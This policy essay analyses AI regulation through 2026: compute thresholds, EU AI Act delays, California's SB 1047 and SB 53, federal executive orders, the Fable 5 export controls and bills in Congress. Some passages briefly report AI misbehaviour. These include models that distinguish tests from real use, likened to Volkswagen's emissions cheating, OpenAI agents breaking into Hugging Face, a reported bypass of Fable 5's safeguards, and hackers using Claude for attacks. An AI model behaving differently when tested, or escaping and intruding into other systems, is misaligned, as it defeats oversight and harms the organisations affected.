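Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with the means to regulate will use them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, compares this to giving the government a hammer and promising it won't imagine nails. He admits he can't rule out abuse. The full essay cites a recent case where the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list and recommend oversight by elected officials.

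They also think that governments write worse rules when they know less about the technology. Whittlestone and Clark predicted the same in 2021, warning that governments surprised by AI would resort to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The nuclear hearings of the 1970s give this some support, since the regulator's own uncertainty about reactor safety was a major cause of delay.

So far, reporting duties have not led steadily to control. The federal duty lasted less than fifteen months, and New York reduced its penalties before its law took effect. California may now tighten SB 53, the kind of expansion opponents predicted, but the pressure to do so came from an attack that the law had not required anyone to report.

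## Rules designed to be revised

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, the attack on Hugging Face showed that the law's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow. Early rules will often contain mistakes like this, because lawmakers write them before seeing the events the rules should cover. Supporters of early rules reply that such mistakes do little harm if someone can correct them quickly. That argument depends heavily on whether the correction happens. In the earlier worked example, a strict rule beat waiting only if the chance of repeal was above 85%.

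### Five ways to build in revision

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the rule's supporters have to win a second vote to keep it. A useful rule can therefore lapse because legislators are busy, or because one faction wants something in exchange for its votes.

A scheduled review requires somebody to study the rule by a set date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting in January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. This kind of review takes few resources, but the rule stays the same unless the legislature acts on the advice.

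A legislature can also let an agency change a threshold without a new law. This is faster, but lobbyists then focus on the agency, and voters have less influence over a number that may determine which companies the law covers.

Some statutes set only a general duty, such as managing risk, and leave the technical details to standards written by engineers, companies and civil society groups. The writers of these standards usually know the technology better than legislators do and can revise a standard without a legislative vote. But large companies can afford to send more staff to the meetings, and nobody knows exactly how to comply until the standard is finished.

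Finally, a rule can require a result and leave the method open. A limit on exhaust gases lets carmakers adopt a better filter as soon as they invent one, but the government has to measure the result reliably. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models that can distinguish a test from real use create a similar problem, even if their developers never intended it.

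### Why training compute was a good guide in 2023

Compute thresholds are a good test of adaptive rules because the technology changed soon after lawmakers chose the numbers.

In 2023 developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that pretraining was then thought to take about 99% of a model's training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that because leading companies all used much the same method, whoever used more compute usually got the more capable model.

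In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The model used the inference-time scaling mentioned earlier, which adds computation after training.

A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Using the model takes about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's threshold. Writing a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute does not change.

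Developers also began using more compute for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that it accounts for 10 to 20% of the total. If the 9 × 10^24 operations in the example were only 80% of the total, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would cross the EU's threshold. Both the AI Act's preamble and SB 53 address this by counting later training, but neither counts the compute that customers use.

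Caputo thought pretraining might also be reaching its limits, because leading models already used about 15 trillion of the roughly 300 trillion tokens of text in existence. The remaining text still left room for a little over four years of growth at the fourfold annual rate, since 20 times as much text allows about 400 times as much compute if developers increase model size and training text together. The stronger evidence he cited was reports that several companies' latest large training runs had disappointed them, though he acknowledged that people disputed this.

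### Limits that are too high and too low

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 now miss some small models that reason well, while covering more and more ordinary models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26, though it outperformed many frontier models at coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

An agency with the power to change the threshold would still have to decide which way to move it. If the purpose is to cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise with the frontier. A limit of 10^25 in 2023, growing fourfold a year, would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026. If the purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall, because developers need less compute each year to produce the same ability. At Barnett's lowest estimate of a threefold annual improvement,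 the same limit would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026, below the rising threshold by a factor of more than 1,700.

People can easily overlook this choice, as the dispute over the EU threshold shows. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision that would add a rebuttal mechanism, letting a developer argue that its model did not belong in the category. Raising the threshold makes sense if the duties are meant for whichever models are currently the most advanced. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor builds a better one.

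### Aiming at a moving target

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that EU lawmakers had repeatedly designed the AI Act around the technical methods of the day, which then changed. Soon after they extended the Act from particular uses of AI to general-purpose models, reasoning models made its compute threshold and pre-release checks a poor fit.

He doubted that governments could see the next change coming. Tracking chips reveals little, since the same chips can run almost anything, and outsiders sometimes learn of a breakthrough only after it is in a product. Waiting for visible effects on jobs or safety leads back to Collingridge's dilemma.

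Leicht considered two ways around this. He supported transparency duties, which work with any technical method, but thought they were too small for the problems people expected AI to cause. If-then rules can be stricter, but their conditions tend to be either too vague to apply or so specific that a developer can train a model to stay below them. They also have little appeal for politicians, who get no credit for a law that does nothing yet. He concluded that nobody knew enough to pass comprehensive regulation, but he also opposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

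Leicht's warning is persuasive for a long statute full of technical detail. But his proposal depends partly on finding reliable signs that a technical method will last, and a government could wait indefinitely for those. The history of the AI Act also supports a less gloomy reading, since EU lawmakers noticed each change and responded to it. The important questions are how long those responses took and what they cost.

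### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.) The law could, for example, cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They compare this to insurance and finance, where products change quickly and American regulators have long supervised the companies.

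One of their reasons is that lawyers will find training compute increasingly hard to define. Should a developer count the compute used to produce artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, when does its training end? Each question has several reasonable answers, and two states that chose different ones could disagree about whether they were regulating the same model. Companies also have a reason to choose whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold.

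Annual spending is easier to audit. The rules could also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its employees. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for supervising companies, because supervising OpenAI would have covered even a model it never meant to release.

There are several objections to this approach:

- **Small developers.** A company that spends little can copy a leading model's methods and publish the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier systems to come from five to ten American firms, but a dangerous ability may reach cheaper models within months.
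- **Another imperfect measure.** A company may spend billions on AI that chooses which videos to show people. A spending threshold also ages as budgets grow, so somebody still has to update it.
- **Avoidance.** A developer could divide its work among subsidiaries and contractors. The law can count related companies together, but it then needs its own complicated definitions.
- **Choice of safeguards.** Knowing that a company is large does not tell an inspector which of its models needs better protection.

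The last objection is the easiest to answer, because Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties may depend on a model's properties. The first is more serious, and for published weights it probably justifies keeping a separate rule for models. SB 53 draws on both approaches by applying most of its duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. But a rich company whose models all stayed below 10^26 would fall outside the law entirely.

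### The AI Act in late 2026

The EU's lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act during the last year or so of negotiations. In November 2023, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead. Because the lawmakers knew they were legislating quickly for a new technology, they included several ways to revise the rules.

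The main rule designed to be revised is *Article 51* of the EU AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, and it also lets the European Commission designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds as technology evolves. It writes these acts itself, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

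The Commission has been slow to use this power. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

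The duties easiest to postpone concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the Commission had asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

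By then the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
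| Threshold for systemic risk | Still 10^25 operations |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | In use but voluntary |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Added by the omnibus, and applies from 2 December 2026 |

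The code of practice was supposed to keep the rules for models current without new legislation, and its drafters used it to cover whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". Companies can still use an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, creates a legal presumption that they comply. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models.

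### Adaptation or retreat

The omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay, that the standards were late and that national authorities were not ready. Both were true, and enforcing duties that companies did not know how to meet would have been expensive and unfair. These reasons concern the cost of the rules. The delay was not a response to new evidence about harm, because nobody had shown that recruitment software was safer than lawmakers had believed in 2024.

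The postponement also created a small case of entrenchment. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The extra sixteen months therefore give companies time to put more exempt products on the market.

Political pressure clearly played a part. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* connects the changes to a debate over competitiveness, and Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were glad of the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but criticizes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave Brussels more time.

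The package also tightened the law in places, so "retreat" is a poor description of the whole. Lawmakers added the ban on sexual images because "nudification" apps had spread since they passed the Act, a clear case of adapting the law to new evidence. They also let the EU's AI Office inspect companies' premises and fine them over AI systems built on their own models. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026), and the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

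Lawmakers changed the high-risk dates by ordinary legislation less than eight months after the Commission's proposal, while the threshold stayed the same even though there is a special procedure for amending it. A deadline probably explains much of the difference. Companies faced new duties in August 2026, so lawmakers had to decide before then, whereas the Commission could leave the threshold alone for another month with few political consequences. Staffing may also have mattered, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

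### Whether rules drift one way

Opponents of early regulation often say that temporary rules become permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is their best example. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

Other expiry clauses have ended rules. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because Congress did not renew it. In Texas, most state agencies close after about twelve years unless the legislature renews them. By its own count, the state has abolished around 40 agencies outright and merged around 50 more after several hundred reviews since the late 1970s. Most agencies survive review, though often with changes. None of these cases is very close to AI safety, but they suggest that rules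 and agencies with an expiry date are usually renewed and occasionally ended.

Reviews have a weaker record when nobody has to act on them. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined nine federal agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules in six years. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while voluntary ones led to changes more often. This does not prove that compulsory reviews are useless, because agencies are likely to choose rules they already suspect need fixing.

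The Clean Air Act requires a review of air-quality standards every five years. But the Environmental Protection Agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when, after a lawsuit, it made the limit ten times stricter. Scientists had learned much more about lead in the meantime, so the old limit had become too lax. The US Treasury's rule on reporting cash transactions became too strict instead. The rule, issued in 1972, required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury could have raised the threshold but left it unchanged for more than fifty years, so inflation made the rule cover payments of ever smaller real value. By 2023, a threshold equivalent to the original would have been over $70,000.

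These cases suggest that rules tend to go unchanged, and that whether they become too strict or too lax depends on what changes around them. The EU's compute threshold has become both. The default outcome when nobody acts is therefore an important part of a rule's design. The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal makes the power more secure but doesn't give anyone a reason to use it.

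A better design would make inaction lead to a result that somebody wants to avoid. The law could raise the threshold by a fixed factor every year unless the Commission published a reason not to. Officials worried about small, capable models would then have to make their case by a deadline. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA changed faster once anyone could propose a change and the agency had to respond.

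### What uncertainty costs companies

Rules that may change are harder to plan for. American companies installed about 13 gigawatts of wind power in 2012, many of them hurrying to finish before a tax credit expired at the end of the year. Congress renewed the credit in early January, but companies installed only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. The credit was a subsidy rather than a restriction, and some of the fall came from companies finishing projects early, but the threat of expiry still disrupted the industry.

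The cost for an AI developer depends on how much of its spending would be wasted if a rule expired. Suppose a security rule will expire in three years unless legislators renew it. A company can buy equipment now for $12 million that lasts ten years, or make temporary arrangements for $3 million a year and buy the equipment only if the rule is renewed. Waiting costs $9 million, plus another $12 million if legislators renew the rule, so buying now is cheaper on average whenever the chance of renewal is above 25%. If the company buys now and the rule expires, it will have spent $3 million more than it needed to.

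Legislators usually renew rules that have expiry dates, so a sensible company will often buy the equipment it needs to comply anyway. The expiry date then saves the company little money unless the rule might actually end. A reporting duty requires hardly any lasting investment, so changing it frequently does much less harm. Rules that require new buildings or specially designed chips need more stability, and legislators can provide some by allowing changes only on fixed dates, with a year's notice.

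The omnibus gave companies much less certainty than that. The old deadline for high-risk uses remained law until six days before it arrived, so a company that had prepared on time had already paid for compliance that slower competitors could put off for sixteen months.

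## The reversal of early US measures and the new ones of 2026

The EU's lawmakers took eight months to postpone part of the AI Act. In the United States, President Trump ended the main federal rule on frontier models with one signature on 20 January 2025. Less than seventeen months later, the same administration made a company cut off access to its newest model. Some people take this history as proof that the 2023 rules came too early, and others as proof that they were too weak.

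### The veto of SB 1047

The first reversal came on 29 September 2024, when California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in the state Senate in February, and the legislature had passed it in August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning some changes, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

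In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a model was used in a risky setting and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of large models. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

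SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the complaint about size explains less than it seems to. The main change was in companies' obligations. SB 53 requires them to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent harm and sometimes keep a model off the market. Between the two bills, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published a report favouring transparency. The year's delay produced a lighter law with better arguments behind it, but California lost the broader incident-reporting duty that would have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

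### Revocation and the fight over state laws

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and he did so in a document that also rescinded 77 other Biden orders and actions, on subjects from climate to immigration. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), that made American "global AI dominance" the goal of national policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. Companies no longer had to report large training runs, but other work done under Biden's order did not end automatically. Senior advisers had to review it first, according to the replacement's text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

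In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute had tested Claude and ChatGPT before the change, but it kept testing models under its new name, and the action plan published that July assigned it to assess their risks to national security.

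Meanwhile, Congress considered preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Many state officials from both parties objected, a compromise to shorten the freeze to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Fewer senators opposed the freeze than the count implies, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for it, and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

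Supporters of preemption failed again that autumn when they tried to add it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge such laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the ones it found most burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some grants from the states concerned. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a regulation authorised by statute. SB 53 therefore took effect three weeks later as planned.

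The reversal left in place the state laws, the federal testing centre, its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies' own safety frameworks. It ended the federal reporting duty, which had been the government's only standing way to make a developer describe an unreleased model.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump ai executive order* (techyes, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI review their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done under Biden.

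The White House planned for Trump to sign an AI order on 21 May, with technology executives present. Trump called the event off because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a narrower version without a ceremony. It shortened the time for government review from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

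Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Agencies design a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
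3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Companies may decline to take part, and the order says that nothing in this process authorises a compulsory licence. The order binds only government agencies, which must, for example, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days.

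The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so it would have done little about the most active model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. The order also focuses on cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to AI security.

Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August, about when it was due, but the administration did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

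### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, a public model, and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The bureau told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model that was not public. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

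Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said the administration had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. The government did not disclose a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

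OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump met leading developers at the White House on 29 September, after the Hugging Face attack and as some AI executives called for slower development. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists what they promised: internal controls on what their models can do, staff with enough authority to stop models breaking into other systems, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding",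 but it has no means of enforcement.

The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The name change does nothing for safety. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That definition could matter more than the name if later laws adopt it.

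In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. The federal government was again asking for some of the information that Biden's order had required, but this time it cited no law that obliged developers to provide it.

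The accord had no dates until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies then agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold the board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

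| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding on companies | Who decides | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order on previews of new models | No | NSA director decides which models count | Mythos |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Commerce Department | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No, but OpenAI complied | The administration, by request | A preview of the model for officials |
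| Early August | Detailed framework, unpublished | No | Agencies and developers | The June order |
| 29 September | Industry accord | No | The companies, their boards and auditors | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | No power to compel announced | Jay Clayton and three vice chairs | Concern about rogue agents |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | No | The task force and six companies | The accord's lack of dates |

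### Whether this amounts to licensing

Observers on the left and right have called the result a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that if the government punishes companies that refuse, a programme is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by 26 June. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

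The two cases in June support them. OpenAI waited for official approval just after its main competitor had lost access to its own customers. But two cases, both about cyberattacks, do not show that every new model needs approval, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The word "licensing" also makes the process sound more formal than it was. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard it has to meet and appeal a refusal, but Anthropic had neither the criteria nor a public procedure.

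Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* suggests that large developers may not mind an informal system. It could protect them from smaller competitors if they help officials choose the trusted partners who get new models early. In Collingridge's terms, the rules could become entrenched along with the companies that helped write them.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier models that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the leading federal proposal a year earlier had been to preempt state laws.

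| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Approval required before any release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government staff inside companies | Federal standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

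SAFE would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one, which would close a gap in the June order. It would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for some unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

The draft's chances are uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, and only one Republican has backed the draft. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy, so the pacing problem affected even proposals that had never become law.

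### Whether early rules provoked a backlash

The best case that the measures of 2023 and 2024 came too soon was made in December 2024, before their repeal. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that advocates had tried to regulate abilities that did not yet exist. To win support they had to describe future dangers vividly, and they lost credibility when some of those dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, looked less urgent than politicians had come to believe. The measures created paperwork immediately, but any benefit was years away. Opponents of SB 1047 also got to know one another, which would make it easier for them to organise next time.

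His last prediction was accurate. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. But SB 1047 and SB 53 are evidence against the rest. The same governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, though no AI catastrophe had happened in between. If invisible harms were the obstacle, SB 53 should have failed too. SB 53's lighter burden better explains the different outcome, and a year of expert advice may also have helped.

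Leicht would have preferred advocates to concentrate on building safety institutes, which place little burden on companies and gain credibility over time. Britain's experience supports that view, since its institute survived a change of government in 2024. The American experience broadly supports it too, since Trump's officials renamed the institute but kept it. Leicht accepted that his argument is weaker if dangers emerge suddenly, because a country with only an institute would have no rule to apply.

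### An order that any president can revoke

AI measures from around the same time, aimed at some of the same dangers, have fared very differently depending on their legal form. Biden created the 2023 reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could end it alone and in a day. Trump's allies needed Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, and they failed twice. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators agreed on within weeks of Biden's order, are also still in force.

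This is strong evidence that the instrument mattered, but it does not explain why the president wanted to revoke the order. A better instrument may not have been available in 2023, when Congress could not agree on any law for frontier models. Biden probably had to choose between a rule that was easy to revoke and no rule. The order brought in some information for a year and cost companies little.

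A statute can also fail to protect a rule, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties shows. But reversing a statute is slower and more public than withdrawing an executive order, which gives companies and citizens time to object. The June 2026 order is as easy to withdraw as Biden's was. The next president could do so in January 2029, or Trump could do so sooner.

### Party politics and lobbying

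Party politics explains the date of the revocation better than arguments about the timing of regulation do. The 2024 Republican platform had called Biden's order dangerous. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, along with dozens of orders that had nothing to do with AI, so officials can hardly have weighed how useful the reports had been.

Partisanship explains the other events less well. Newsom and some of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, including Nancy Pelosi, are Democrats. Nearly every Republican senator voted against the freeze on state laws. Above all, the federal government changed course in 2026 under the same president and party, when the most obvious thing that had changed was the technology.

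Lobbying probably influenced the content of the rules more than whether they were adopted. The June order's review period fell by two-thirds after companies objected, but Trump still signed the order. The industry was also divided. On the day of the signing, OpenAI published a paper on governing frontier models, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

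### What the early work left behind

On a more hopeful reading, the first measures prepared the government to respond in 2026. The 2024 testing agreements gave CAISI a working relationship with two leading developers, and three others joined within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble ones Biden had assigned. SAFE would also build on CAISI by letting it enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities.

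But the government made surprisingly little use of this preparation. The June order gave the main decisions to the NSA and reduced NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to an adviser. According to the Atlantic Council, CAISI was underfunded and had no confirmed director. Researchers at Amazon, rather than government testers, reportedly found the flaw that led to the Fable 5 order. The Commerce Department then used export controls, which it had applied to encryption and military software for decades and could have used even if nobody had passed an AI rule in 2023.

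### Evidence that would separate the readings

The evidence so far suggests a mix of causes. Trump revoked Biden's order because of party politics, and could do so easily because it was an executive order, not a statute. A backlash contributed to the defeat of SB 1047, but it seems to have been more about what the bill required than when it was introduced. The claim that early work sped up the 2026 response is plausible but has the least support.

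Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment. Government records of who tested Mythos and GPT-5.6, and with which methods, would show whether the work of 2023 and 2024 was useful. If many Republicans vote for SAFE after a year of public incidents, the backlash reading will look stronger, because visible harm will have persuaded people whom forecasts did not. If a new president from the other party scraps the June order in 2029 even though the danger is now visible, party and legal form will look more important than timing. If California's legislature repeals SB 53 before it has reports to judge, that would count against the view that statutes are much safer than orders.

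### How quickly the government acted

Opponents of early rules often assume that governments will act once a danger is clear. In 2026 the federal government did act, at times very fast. The first binding measure came six to ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, depending on which day in April one counts from. But in November 2025 Anthropic had already reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations with little human help. Counted from that report, the delay was about seven months.

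Loss of control is a worse case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the voluntary accord followed eleven weeks later. By early December, nearly five months after the attack, no federal rule required developers to contain their agents during tests or report escapes. Even if Congress passed SAFE on 1 January 2027, most of its provisions would not apply until July 2028, two years after the attack. The commerce secretary would, however, get emergency powers almost at once.

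Ball was right in 2024 to doubt that governments would stay indifferent, but their interest did not quickly turn into general rules. The quick action worked on one company that ran its own models and could switch them off within hours, but it would not have worked on a foreign developer who had published a model's weights. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six or seven months behind in cyber ability, which would put an open equivalent of the April version of Mythos at around October or November 2026. This is only a rough guide because the estimate compares public models and Mythos was restricted. On this evidence, a government that starts after the warning can stop a product in time but may be too late to stop an ability from spreading.

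### Openness and legal basis

The 2023 rules were easier to inspect. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set a numerical threshold that any developer could check. It also named the statute it relied on, a Cold War law on defence production, so critics who thought the law a poor fit could object to it specifically. The Commerce Department later published a draft rule and asked for comments.

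The June 2026 order cites no statute for its previews, and it does not need one while they remain voluntary. A classified test sets its threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check for mistakes, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests and that NIST publish the criteria. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers, but that risk does not justify hiding how the government picks the firms that get new models first.

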